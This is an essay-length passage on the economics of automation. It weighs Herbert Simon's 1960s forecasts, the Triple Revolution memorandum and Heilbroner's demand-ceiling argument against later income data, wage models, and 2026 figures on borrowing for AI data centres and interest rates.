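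Simon did better on occupations. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the essay "remarkably prescient" compared with most other predictions, if a little too optimistic about computers, and base a course on work around it. They report that from the end of the 1960s managers, professionals and sales staff grew rapidly in number, as did janitors, security guards and food service workers, while blue-collar and clerical work saw large declines. These changes, including the growth in sales staff, fit Simon's forecast reasonably well.

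The survival of the occupations Simon named is weaker support for his reasoning than it looks. The notes give two other causes for the long movement of workers from farms to factories to services. Productivity has risen fastest in farming and slowest in services, and people spend more of their income on services as they get richer. Someone could have forecast more waiters and salesmen on those grounds without considering computers. And companies still employed janitors in 1985 because they had no robot that could do the job. There had hardly been any cases of people keeping work that machines could also do because the machines were more useful elsewhere.

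Langlois thinks the essay holds up well anyway, because whether computers can match people is the wrong question. Companies build machines to do a few things fast, and would do so even if engineers could build flexible ones, because removing variation from the work is almost always cheaper. A computer maker such as Dell can let customers choose among many processors and drives, as long as it sets the options in advance. Banks could standardize cash withdrawals, and cash machines replaced many tellers. Restaurants tried to replace waiters with the automat and failed. On this view, the people who remain handle whatever the standard options don't cover.

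This explains a good deal about automation up to 2002, including why so much of it resembles railway track rather than an artificial person. But it depends on relative costs, and flexibility can become cheaper.

### The company of 2026

AI systems now do much of the problem solving that Simon expected of them by 1970, while robots are further behind. Simon was right that machines would match the human brain before the hands and legs, but his dates were decades too early. Langlois, writing more than forty years after the essay, still found machines far from matching human perception and movement.

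General-purpose AI could weaken Langlois's argument that companies will keep preferring narrow machines. To use a narrow machine, a company has to pay engineers to design it and rearrange the work around it. A general-purpose model spreads the cost of its flexibility over every task it is used for. A small workshop or hotel might therefore one day buy a robot for jobs that were never worth automating separately, the small-scale jobs for hand and eye that Simon expected people to keep. Demand for such robots will depend on their cost per hour of useful work.

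Checking hardly appears on Simon's list, except as part of maintaining the system that does the work. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argued in May 2026 that checking what AI produces is the task that remains for people. If only people can do this checking, it will cap output, as inspection does in the last column of the table.

Whether people keep the job of checking depends on the kind of work. In the 1957 talk, Simon and Newell mentioned in passing that a simple algorithm could verify a mathematical proof, and that the hard part was finding one. Machines can check results of that sort better than people can, and much software comes with tests that a computer runs automatically. The same talk also describes an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, where the goal is vague and no procedure will certify that the draft is good. Frey's argument is stronger here, since somebody has to decide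 what the company wants. Even so, an AI that is better than the executive at spotting a bad clause could do most of the reading, and the executive's share might shrink to a few minutes. People may also keep some checking because a law or a customer requires a human signature. That would slow production as much as a technical limit, but a legislature could repeal the law.

### Some work, at some wage

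Janitors, guards and food service workers were the lowest paid of the occupations that grew after the 1960s. They have the flexible hands and legs that Simon thought would be hardest to replace with machines, but this did not make them expensive to hire. Langlois defends such jobs on grounds unrelated to pay. He argues, perhaps correctly, that a truck driver or a hairdresser switches between many tasks and so escapes the mind-numbing repetition that Adam Smith feared.

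Once machines can do the same work, comparative advantage also puts a ceiling on wages. Suppose robot time costs $200 an hour and a robot inspects ten housings in that time, which comes to $20 per housing. The shop will then pay a worker who inspects one housing an hour no more than $20 an hour. If robot time falls to $20 an hour, the ceiling falls to $2 an hour.

Prices fall too, which partly offsets the drop in pay. Leaving materials aside, a housing costs $22 to make before the change and $2.20 after it, so an hour's pay buys about nine-tenths of a housing in either case. That is more than workers could make alone, since cutting and inspecting one housing takes them two hours. But robots have not made everything cheaper. Land, for example, costs the same as before, so when an hour's pay falls from $20 to $2, it buys a tenth as much land.

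The advantage also shrinks if the robot improves most at the job that people have kept. Once it can inspect 100 housings an hour, as many as it can cut, people are no longer relatively better at either task. An hour's pay then buys half a housing, which is what the worker could have made without the robot. In this example, people can always earn as much as they could have produced without the machines, provided they can still afford the land and materials they need to live and work, and employing them costs nothing beyond their wages. If supervising a worker and correcting mistakes costs more than the work is worth, no employer will offer the job at any wage.

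In *The Shape of Automation* Simon noted a comparison between workers and horses, which Gray's review repeats. The number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million in 1915 to 2 million by 1960, because a horse could "no longer produce enough to pay its keep". Horses still had a comparative advantage, since there must always have been some job at which a horse compared least badly with a tractor, but that job earned too little to cover the cost of the horse's feed.

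Simon's answer about wages, which he set out in 1965, relied on the scarcity of capital. He also proposed a moral rule that a society that gains from a change should "compensate generously" the people it harms. This rule can protect a worker's income when the market wage falls, but it depends on a political decision that comparative advantage does not bring about.

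## The Triple Revolution memorandum and Heilbroner: demand as the limit

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum that made the decade's strongest case that machines were about to transform production. The committee saw no shortage of labour, capital or inventions that might slow the change. It thought the limit was demand, because too few people would be able to afford what the machines made if they could not find jobs that paid enough to live on. It told Johnson that the loss of these customers was already holding back the American economy.

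### Almost unlimited output

Thirty-four people signed the memorandum, few of them economists. They included the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin, the publisher of *Scientific American*, a car worker and a retired brigadier general. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal signed but said he agreed broadly, "though not entirely so".

The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and production. In production, the combination of computers and self-regulating machines had begun what the committee called cybernation. The result would be "almost unlimited productive capacity" that needed less and less human labour. But most Americans could buy things only because they had jobs. A worker replaced by a machine had to live on unemployment insurance or welfare and became a "minimum consumer". Firms then stopped making the goods this worker would have bought, so other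 workers lost their jobs and spending fell again. The committee called the link between jobs and incomes "the main brake" on a cybernated economy.

The committee had some evidence that this was already happening. A durable machine could cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced, so it would pay for itself in four months, ignoring running costs. Official unemployment had not fallen below 5.5 per cent in the 1960s. The committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out those who had given up looking. Military and space spending absorbed about a tenth of national output, and the committee believed unemployment would be several times higher without it.

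"The Triple Revolution" mainly proposed guaranteeing every individual and family an adequate income as a right, to replace the patchwork of welfare. For the transition, it proposed public works, up to a million low-cost homes a year, 100,000 more teachers trained annually, and government licensing to control the speed of cybernation. These measures were small compared with the problem it described. By its own estimate, $2 billion a year of public works would create 300,000 to 400,000 jobs. Two signers, the car worker James Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald, objected to this part of the plan because they expected machines to take the new jobs too.

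A White House assistant replied two weeks later with thanks and a list of what the President was already doing, including his request for a commission on technological change. The press took more interest. Over 500 newspapers and magazines covered the memorandum within about a year, according to the conservative journal Modern Age.

### Six per cent a year

In *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, Ben Seligman, a signer who directed research for the retail clerks' union, calculated how fast output would have to grow to keep unemployment from rising. Productivity growth had quickened after the war and then risen again, from about 3 per cent a year between 1947 and 1960 to 3.6 per cent between 1960 and 1963. If each worker produces 3.6 per cent more and total output stays the same, employers need about 3.6 per cent fewer workers. With 60 million people in the private labour force,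 the economy therefore had to create 2.1 million jobs a year to replace those lost, and another 1.5 million for young people starting work. Output would have to grow by about 6 per cent a year to create them all. Seligman did not think firms would find buyers for that much output, since "there is no market when there are no jobs".

In August 1965 The New York Review of Books published a rebuttal by the sociologist Daniel Bell, who did almost the same sum. Three per cent of 70 million workers came to about 2 million jobs a year. But Bell concluded that the economy had grown too slowly, and that the government could speed up growth by spending more on housing, transport, health and education. He cited an estimate that output had to grow by 4.5 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady, a rate it had reached in only three of the previous eight years.

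Bell also doubted that productivity was accelerating much, because the largest postwar gains had come from farming. Seligman's figure of 3.6 per cent covers three years, most of them during a recovery from recession. Productivity usually rises quickly in a recovery because firms give underused staff more to do.

Another figure from Bell, published that November, is stronger evidence against the memorandum. He thought that running every plant in the country at full capacity would raise national output by no more than 7 or 8 per cent. If he was right, ending the shortage of demand would have given the United States about two years of good growth, after which it would have faced ordinary shortages of workers and machines.

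Unemployment fell below 4 per cent by the spring of 1966, without a guaranteed income. The build-up in Vietnam helped, and the committee could have pointed to that as more evidence that the economy relied on military spending. But Bell had already noted that West Germany, France, Japan and several other countries had maintained full employment for ten years without a war.

*The Cybernation Revolution*, a recent Free Systems essay on the politics of AI, treats the memorandum as a cautionary tale because the mass loss of jobs never came, though the essay's writer suspects that AI may be different. The committee was badly wrong about what the machines of 1964 could do, so its argument about how mass unemployment would affect demand was never properly tested.

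### Farm, factory, office

Robert Heilbroner, another signer, made a similar argument but expected the change to be slower. In a 1965 essay quoted by Akst, he wrote that machines had transformed farming and manufacturing and now threatened the "sorting, filing, checking, calculating" skills of office workers. Displaced farm and factory workers had moved into services, which had been slow to mechanize, as Heilbroner later pointed out. Once machines could do service work too, he expected the private market to run out of jobs for displaced workers.

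In March 1966, reviewing Herbert Simon's *The Shape of Automation* and a book by Theobald, Heilbroner also argued that demand has a limit. He thought that even if most of the population could find work as "psychiatrists, artists, or whatever", people would eventually want no more of the things that markets sell.

Under such a ceiling, higher productivity reduces work instead of raising output. If productivity grows by 3 per cent a year, the hours needed to make a fixed quantity of goods halve in about 23 years. A country could respond by cutting a 40-hour week to 20 hours. If it kept the 40-hour week, it would need only half its workforce.

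### The argument with Simon

Simon had forecast that average family income would reach $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, in 1966 dollars. Heilbroner's review extended the forecast to $56,000 by 2025, $112,000 by 2045 and $224,000 a century ahead. He thought demand would reach a ceiling long before then, unless the economy was to become "a collective vomitorium". He attributed growth of 3 per cent a year to Simon, but doubling every twenty years takes 3.5 per cent. At 3 per cent, $28,000 in 2006 would become about $89,000 by 2045, rather than $112,000.

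Simon replied in May. He agreed that machines had displaced workers from farms and factories, but said machines had not displaced them from the labour market. After fifty years of technical progress at nearly the current pace, unemployment was below 4 per cent and falling. He trusted people, "given a little advance warning", to find reasonable ways of spending the $112,000. He asked whether Heilbroner expected to have trouble spending $14,000 himself, or was worried only about the common man. Simon wrote that the economic problems of this generation and the next were "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance".

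In a reply printed in the same issue of The New York Review of Books, Heilbroner conceded that the ceiling was not close. He expected it in 50 to 75 years, between 2016 and 2041. But he complained that Simon had missed the main point, which did not depend on a ceiling. If machines displaced people from services as effectively as they had from farms and factories, the remaining remedies would be public jobs, shorter hours and earlier retirement. He called this a guess, but Simon's fifty years of evidence could not refute it, because for most of that time machines had hardly entered the services where displaced workers found jobs.

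Theobald criticized Heilbroner from the opposite side, accusing him of wanting both to prepare for a guaranteed income and to wait and see. The Triple Revolution memorandum, which Heilbroner had signed, called for an unqualified right to an income, but he now supported one only for the poor because he thought a wider one would, for the time being, seriously damage the market system. A reader from New Hampshire suggested that everyone was overlooking education, which was hiring rapidly. Heilbroner estimated that education employed about 2 per cent of workers in 1960 and might employ 3 or 4 per cent by 1975.

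### What families actually earned

We can check Simon's forecasts against the Census Bureau's records of family income, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes in its FRED database. FRED's *Mean Family Income in the United States* (2025) lists the 1966 average as $8,395, and its *Real Mean Family Income in the United States* (2026), which adjusts for inflation, lists it as $68,190 in 2025 prices. Dividing later inflation-adjusted incomes by 8.12, the ratio of these two numbers, converts them to 1966 dollars. The table also includes the median, the income of the family in the middle, from FRED's *Real Median Family Income in the United States* (2026).

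| Year | Forecast | Average family income | Median family income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | | $8,400 | $7,500 |
| 1986 | $14,000 (Simon) | $11,300 | $9,500 |
| 2006 | $28,000 (Simon) | $14,500 | $11,000 |
| 2025 | $56,000 (Heilbroner's extension) | $18,800 | $13,600 |

Simon's forecast was about a quarter too high for 1986 and nearly double the actual average for 2006. Average income first passed $14,000 in 2000, fourteen years late, and the median family had still not reached it in 2025. The Census figures leave out employers' payments for health insurance, and families have become smaller, so living standards have risen somewhat more than the table suggests, but not by enough to account for the gap.

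Average income grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 1966 and 2006, well below the 3.5 per cent that Simon's figures required. A lasting shortage of buyers probably doesn't explain the gap, because it should have held prices down, and the same Census series imply that prices roughly tripled between 1966 and 1986. Simon was therefore right that scarcity would remain the problem, and some of the best evidence is that income grew more slowly than he forecast.

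The gap between the two income columns supports part of the worry in the memorandum. The average was 11 per cent above the median in 1966 and 38 per cent above it in 2025, so a growing share of income went to families at the top. Total demand kept growing despite this shift.

Heilbroner's ceiling has not been tested. An income of $112,000 in 1966 dollars is about $910,000 today, and at 1.4 per cent growth the average family would take about another 130 years to reach it. Some families already earn that much and seem to find uses for the money, though they save a larger share of it than other people do.

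### Nothing left to want, or no money to buy it

In Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, Simon joked that the alarmists expected people to eat until they vomited, even though they would have no jobs and so couldn't buy food. The joke exposes a real confusion between two claims. Heilbroner's ceiling is satiation, where people have money but want nothing more. The committee argued instead that people would lose their income, so they would still want plenty but couldn't pay for it. A guaranteed income would raise output if the problem is lost income, but would raise it little if people are satiated.

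Bell's figures are evidence against satiation, at least for the 1960s. He cited an estimate that modest national goals for health, education, cities and transport would cost about $150 billion more in 1975 than the country's whole output. Heilbroner could have accepted this, because his ceiling on demand applied to goods sold on the market, and the government would buy much of what was on Bell's list.

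Lost income does not necessarily reduce total demand either. When machines replace workers, the wages that firms save become profits, lower prices or payments to the makers of the machines. Whether total spending falls depends on what the people who receive that money do with it. In a simple model with no foreign trade,

$$Y=\frac{I}{1-\lambda c_w-(1-\lambda)c_o}$$

where *Y* is total spending, *I* is investment plus government purchases, and λ (lambda) is the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers. Workers spend a fraction *c_w* of their income on consumption, and owners of capital spend a fraction *c_o*. Suppose workers spend 90 per cent, owners spend 50 per cent, and *I* is 26. With a labour share of 60 per cent, total spending is 100. If the labour share drops to 40 per cent and nothing else changes, total spending falls to about 76. If investment or government purchases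 then rise from 26 to 34, it returns to 100. And if owners spend 90 per cent of their income, as workers do, the change in the labour share has no effect on total spending.

Wassily Leontief made a related point in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, when he reviewed the report of the President's commission. He compared workers to horses, as Simon had, but drew a different lesson. When tractors and cars replaced horses, oat sales collapsed for lack of effective demand. Gasoline sales soon exceeded the highest level forage sales had ever reached, and the economy kept growing. Any horses that owned stocks and bonds would have prospered. Leontief therefore saw the issue as how workers and owners divide the national income, which more government spending would not settle. He thought a minimum income could offset the loss to workers if Congress took the idea seriously.

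### Both claims in the argument about AI

Elon Musk made the satiation claim at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. He predicted that robots and AI will "saturate human needs" (Euronews, 2026) and that people will no longer be able to think of anything to ask robots for. He presented this as the good outcome, not as an obstacle.

Fast growth would make satiation a more practical question than it was for Simon. If average family income grew by 25 per cent a year, it would rise from its 2025 level to Heilbroner's $112,000 in eight years instead of 130. But by then the average family would be about six times as rich, so the economy would already have been transformed. Satiation could therefore end a period of explosive growth, but it gives little reason to think one cannot start. A more immediate possibility is that people get enough of the goods machines make cheaply and spend the rest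 of their income on services that are slow to automate, which are the subject of William Baumol's 1967 model.

Lost income is the more common worry. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, and the entrepreneur Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It presents an imagined history in which AI is, in Brady's (2026) words, "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". It calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that enriches the owners of computing power without reaching ordinary consumers.

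The trading firm Citadel Securities replied by blaming the alarm on ignorance of basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Its evidence included an 11 per cent rise over a year in job postings for software engineers (IBTimes UK, *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*). That is decent evidence that AI had not yet emptied an occupation it might have been expected to hit early, but it has no bearing on what would happen to spending if AI did replace workers on a large scale.

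Two economic models from March 2026 address that question. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, firms replace workers with AI, consumption falls as wages fall, and firms with shrinking profit margins adopt AI even faster. New work for people, such as overseeing AI systems, counteracts this. If the economy always creates such work faster than AI displaces people, the labour share does not fall and the feedback loop never starts. This resembles Heilbroner's disagreement with Simon, except that new tasks take the place of the service sector.

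*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds a reason firms might automate even when it hurts them all. Suppose ten equal firms sell to the same customers. Replacing one worker saves a firm $30,000 a year but removes $50,000 of customer spending, a loss the ten firms share equally. The firm that automates loses $5,000 in sales and comes out $25,000 ahead. If all ten do it, each saves $30,000 but loses $50,000 in sales. In the full model, a tax on profits does not change how much firms automate. Of the six policies the paper considers, only a tax on automation, equal to the sales a firm's rivals lose when it automates, fully corrects the problem. In the example, that tax would be $45,000 for each worker replaced.

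The less owners spend, the larger the trap. In the model's baseline, they spend nothing on the firms' products, which is a harsher assumption than the 50 per cent in the example above. Owners who put their profits into more machines would also be customers, but of the companies that build robots, chips and power stations.

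## Herbert Simon in 1965: scarce capital and the level of wages

Building robots, chips and power stations requires savings. In the first chapter of *The Shape of Automation* (1965), Herbert Simon argued that whether workers gain from new machines depends on how readily people provide those savings. He concluded that as long as the interest rate stays constant, "an advance in technology can only produce a rising level of real wages". The economics blog Digitopoly reproduces this conclusion and the few lines of algebra behind it. In his 1966 letter, Simon complained that Robert Heilbroner's review had not discussed the chapter.

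### One good and two costs

Simon imagined an economy that makes a single good, which people can either consume or use as capital, much as farmers can eat grain or sow it. The number of workers is fixed. Making one unit of the good takes *a* units of labour and *b* units of capital. Firms pay a wage *w* for labour, and for each unit of capital they have to give back the unit and pay interest on it at the rate *r*. If the good sells for 1, competition keeps its cost at 1 too:

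$$w\,a+(1+r)\,b=1$$

Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.4 and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Capital then costs 0.42 per unit of output, which leaves 0.58 to pay for half a unit of labour, so the wage is 1.16.

Now somebody invents a technique that needs more capital but 40 per cent less labour per unit, with *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.6. At the old wage a unit costs 0.978 to make, so a firm that switches earns a profit of about 2 per cent. Other firms copy it and expand, but they can only get workers by hiring them away from each other. If savers will lend any amount at 5 per cent, firms bid up the wage to about 1.23, which eliminates the profit and leaves workers better off than before.

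The result does not depend on these numbers. Firms adopt a technique only if it costs less than 1 at the current wage and interest rate. If the interest rate cannot move, only a higher wage can bring the cost back to 1. Workers receive the whole gain even from an invention that saves only capital. If *b* fell from 0.4 to 0.3 while *a* stayed at 0.5, the wage would rise to 1.37 and lenders would still earn 5 per cent.

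Simon's equation assumes that firms sell everything they make and that everyone has a job, so it does not address the Ad Hoc Committee's fear that displaced workers would stop buying.

### Where the capital comes from

Simon saw one way for technology to lower wages. A technique might need so much more capital that it created a shortage and pushed interest rates up sharply.

An economy of 100 workers needs 80 units of capital to employ them all with the old technique and 200 to employ them all with the new one. Suppose savers provide only 140. Half the workers can then switch, and firms compete for capital instead of for labour. The interest rate rises until the two techniques cost the same:

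$$0.5\,w+0.4\,(1+r)=1,\qquad 0.3\,w+0.6\,(1+r)=1$$

The solution is an interest rate of about 11.1 per cent and a wage of about 1.11, less than workers earned before the invention.

| | Old technique | New technique, scarce capital | New technique, plentiful capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 80 | 140 | 200 |
| Interest rate | 5% | 11.1% | 5% |
| Wage | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Total wages | 116 | 111 | 123 |
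| Total interest | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Total income | 120 | 127 | 133 |

When capital is scarce, the invention raises total income by about 6 per cent, but workers receive 4 per cent less than before and lenders receive nearly four times as much as before. Capital is the bottleneck because it limits how many workers can use the new technique. Lenders gain more than the entire increase in total income.

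The better the invention, the higher the interest rate can go before workers lose. With this one, the limit is about 8.7 per cent. If the new technique needed only 0.2 units of labour, the limit would be 28 per cent.

How long the shortage lasts depends on savers. If a return of 11 per cent persuades them to build up the missing 60 units of capital, and they then accept 5 per cent again, the wage ends up at 1.23 and the loss is temporary. If they will hold that much capital only at a permanently higher return, part of the loss may be permanent.

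### Workers and horses

Simon opened the chapter with the horses whose work no longer covered the cost of their upkeep. He thought their history was a poor guide to the future of workers, because owners kept fewer horses once demand fell, but the number of people looking for work does not fall just because employers need less labour.

In the equation, a horse is capital. Labour is the only input in fixed supply, so under competition the gains go to labour. But fixed supply helps workers only while firms need them to expand. If firms stop needing them, fixed supply hurts workers, because their number doesn't fall to keep wages up.

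*Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts how horses also did well out of technical progress for a long time. A horse on a canal towpath could move about 50 times the weight it could pull on a road, yet canals did not reduce the overall demand for horses. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations. A forecaster in 1900 who relied on this record would have seen no reason to worry. Horses were replaced only when engines could do nearly all their jobs. This happened even though the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, probably because stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not become cheaper to match.

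### Rediscovery in 2019

Simon's theorem was so little known that two economists at the London School of Economics, Caselli and Manning, proved it again in *Robot Arithmetic* (2019), which allows for many goods and many kinds of worker. Digitopoly's writer told them about Simon's book too late for them to acknowledge it.

Their fuller working paper of the same name, Caselli and Manning (2017), contains three results, all of which compare economies that have finished adjusting:

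- Average real wages rise if capital goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.
- At least one kind of worker must gain, even if capital goods do become relatively more expensive.
- Every kind of worker gains if people can move freely between occupations, since relative wages then stay fixed.

The condition about capital goods is new, because in Simon's economy capital and consumer goods are the same thing. A Digitopoly reader's mistake shows why the condition matters. The reader started with a wage of 0.9 and an interest rate of 10 per cent, made capital 10 per cent more productive, cut the price of the good by 10 per cent, and found that the wage fell to 0.8. But the reader left the price of capital unchanged. In Simon's economy it would also fall by 10 per cent, so the wage would stay at 0.9 and buy more. If capital did stay at its old price while consumer goods got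 cheaper, the reader would be right, and workers would lose slightly. Most data show capital goods getting cheaper relative to consumer goods, so the condition has usually held.

Caselli and Manning also assume that competition is perfect, the interest rate is constant, and doubling all inputs doubles output. They show that if new technology raises the interest rate, workers gain only if the extra output exceeds the extra interest on capital already in use. They treat such a rise as a hypothetical possibility. In standard models the long-run interest rate depends on growth and on how impatient people are, and they see no reason why robots would make people more impatient.

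### Savers who want a higher return

The economist Benjamin Moll soon commented under the blog post that he and two colleagues had a project to "break this result". In *Uneven Growth* (2022), Moll, Rachel and Restrepo cite Simon's book as an example of a theory in which savers supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, an assumption they consider extreme.

In their model people build up wealth out of their wages, but fortunes don't last. Each year some households lose everything they own, perhaps because an investment fails or because a rich person spends the money instead of leaving it to heirs. Other households have to save enough to replace it, and they do so only if the return is higher than their impatience alone would require. In the long run,

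$$r=\rho+p\,\sigma\,\alpha$$

where ρ (rho) measures impatience, *p* is the rate at which households lose their wealth, and α (alpha) is capital's share of income after wear and tear. In this formula σ is not the elasticity between capital and labour but a measure of how reluctant people are to let their consumption vary over time. Automation raises capital's share, so it raises the return permanently. Simon's case is the one where *p* is zero and the return never changes.

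A second formula divides the gain between workers and owners:

$$\text{productivity gain}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{rise in wages}+\alpha\times\text{rise in the cost of capital}$$

Here α is capital's share of income before deducting wear and tear, and all three changes are percentages. If that share is 34.5 per cent and productivity rises by 2.5 per cent, an increase of about 7 per cent in the cost of using capital is enough to keep wages from rising.

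Moll and colleagues apply the model to the American economy between 1980 and 2014, when capital's share rose from 34.5 to 43 per cent. They assume that automation caused this rise and cut the cost of the tasks it affected by 30 per cent, which raises productivity by only 2.5 per cent. The return on wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent, and output rises by 11 per cent. The average wage is 3 per cent lower in 2020 and 1 per cent lower in the long run, but it would end up higher if savers behaved as Simon assumed.

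This is a serious objection to the theorem, because a rise in returns of less than one percentage point is enough to reverse its conclusion. But the objection depends heavily on the small productivity gain from the machines in the example. By the same formula, a gain of 5 per cent would have left workers better off.

Returns are also hard to observe. The interest rate on government bonds fell for most of the period, which looks like evidence against the model. Moll and his colleagues reply that the relevant measure is the overall return on investors' wealth, including shares and businesses, which they estimate has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980.

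### Paying for data centres

Spending on AI data centres is a good test of whether capital is scarce, because few industries have ever needed so much so quickly. According to Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time*, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will together invest $730 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Roytburg (2026), in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*, reports that such spending now takes up nearly all the cash that the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, earn from their operations. The five largest therefore borrow. They issued an average of $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, $121 billion in 2025, and $222 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The last figure is from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), as cited in Infobae's *Las empresas que construyen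 centros de datos para IA* (2026).

Interest rates have risen at the same time. The yield on ten-year US government bonds went above 5.3 per cent in October, its highest since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*. It was back to about 5.0 per cent on 4 December (RTTNews' *Treasuries Move Notably Higher Following Soft Jobs Data* (2026)). Vossos's *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* reports that average yields on corporate bonds had risen by about 1.2 percentage points during the year, to 5.97 per cent. It also reports that companies sold about 30 per cent more bonds in 2026 than a year earlier even as yields climbed, whereas in the ten years to 2025 they tended to borrow less when yields rose. One would expect yields and borrowing to rise together if demand for capital had jumped and savers wanted a higher return to meet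 it.

AI companies are not the only possible cause. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in September that "the competition for capital is real", but he also named a stronger economy and the war with Iran. Roytburg adds that most bond investors blame the federal deficit. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that investors now demand a higher interest premium on hyperscalers' bonds than before, which makes those bonds a less close substitute for government debt.

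The research office AMRO tried to isolate the effect by looking at days when hyperscalers announced new bonds. The ten-year government yield rose by 0.038 percentage points more on those days than on others, and most of this was a rise in the real yield, which excludes expected inflation (Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026)). Multiplying this by the 14 bond issues in the sample gives a crude total of about half a percentage point. That total is too low if investors expected the deals, and too high if the effects faded. The BIS did find the effect of AI financing news in 2026 to be small and brief.

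A rise of half a point could still matter for wages. In the model of Moll and his colleagues, capital costs about 12 per cent a year to use, including wear and tear, so an extra half point raises its cost by about 4 per cent. With capital earning 43 per cent of income, AI would have to raise productivity by a little under 2 per cent to keep the average wage from falling. It may not have done so yet. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff study, that AI's effect on aggregate productivity still appears small, at a time when most firms use it lightly or not at all. But 2 per cent is a small gain for a technology that is supposed to transform the economy.

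Higher interest rates raise the yearly cost of long-lived capital proportionally more than that of short-lived capital. A chip that wears out in five years costs 20 per cent of its price each year in depreciation and another 5 per cent in interest, so adding 1.2 percentage points to the interest rate raises its yearly cost by about 5 per cent. The same change raises the yearly cost of a house that lasts 50 years by about 17 per cent. Scarce capital is therefore more likely to stop people building houses than to stop Microsoft buying chips. Lebanon24's *طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي تزاحم الاقتصاد الأميركي وترفع كلفة الاقتراض* reports that spending on data-centre construction rose by about 73 per cent in a year while spending on homes and offices fell, and that the 30-year mortgage rate reached about 7.4 per cent in October, up from 6 per cent before the war.

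Higher borrowing costs do affect weaker AI companies. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, had to pay more than 10 per cent interest on a loan in July, whereas Microsoft and Alphabet have so far carried on as before (Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates*).

The condition about the price of capital goods seems less likely to hold than it did in 2019. Carollo and colleagues find that memory chips and software have become expensive enough to push up overall inflation, and they expect that some prices may rise further while demand exceeds what factories can make. Energy is also expensive, though the war makes it hard to tell how much data centres contribute. But they also cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. If that is right, the chip cost of a given piece of AI work would halve in a year even if chips became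 50 per cent more expensive. That makes a lasting shortage less likely for AI than for a technology whose need for capital stayed the same.

### Unequal workers, land and energy

Even when the average wage rises, Caselli and Manning note, most workers may be worse off, and employers may not want some kinds of labour at any wage. Free movement between occupations would prevent this, but people mostly choose an occupation once, when they are young. A 50-year-old translator can't easily become an electrician when electricians' pay rises. The government could tax those who gain and compensate the rest. Caselli and Manning think this would not require a tax on robots, though they recognize that the politics would be difficult.

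Owners of capital also differ from one another. In the model of Moll and colleagues, higher returns make large fortunes grow faster, and automation of routine jobs accounts for about three-quarters of the increase in inequality at the top of the US income distribution since 1980.

Simon's equation leaves out land and energy, so labour is the only input that cannot expand. If another input were also fixed, its owners could collect the gain instead of workers. In the example, the new technique saves 0.022 per unit at the old wage and interest rate. If firms competing for building sites and electricity pushed up those costs by more than 0.022 per unit, the wage would fall even if the interest rate stayed the same. Caselli and Manning's example of a fixed input is a rare earth that every robot needs.

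### Machines that need no workers

The theorem breaks down completely if a technique uses no labour. When *a* is zero, the wage drops out of the equation, so a higher wage can't eliminate the profit. Firms keep borrowing to build more machines until the interest rate rises enough to eliminate it. People can still work with the old technique, but they have to compete for capital that would earn the new, higher rate elsewhere.

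| Capital per unit of output, with no labour | Interest rate | Wage with the old technique |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 150% | 0 |

More saving would help workers in an ordinary capital shortage, but it would not help them here. The interest rate is high because any amount of capital can be invested in machines at that return, not because capital is scarce. If owners reinvested all their returns at 25 per cent, the economy would eventually grow at 25 per cent a year while the wage stayed at 1.00.

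Sachs and Benzell reach a bleaker result in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*. More productive robots raise output for a time but can lower wages and consumption by reducing the demand for labour. Restrepo has since argued that wages would come to depend on the computing power needed to replace a worker.

Wages could hold steady if the tools workers use also improved quickly. A simple model in the discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history* has people with equipment compete against robots that operate without people. Wages in the model hold steady if the technology that helps people improves about a third as fast as the robots. If robots improve by 10 per cent a year, that technology has to improve by about 3.3 per cent a year, somewhat faster than the usual 2 per cent growth in output per worker.

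Interest rates don't suggest that investors expect anything like this soon. On 3 December 2026 the ten-year real yield on US government bonds was 2.93 per cent, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). Investors who thought machines would earn 25 per cent well before 2036 would have little reason to lend for ten years at that rate, though bond investors have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do.

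## The National Commission of 1966: how fast inventions spread

A machine shop that can afford a new machine may still take years to order it, install it and learn to use it. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress tried to find out how long such changes take across a whole economy. Congress created the commission in August 1964, five months after the Triple Revolution memorandum, because many legislators feared that technology had caused the high unemployment of the previous decade.

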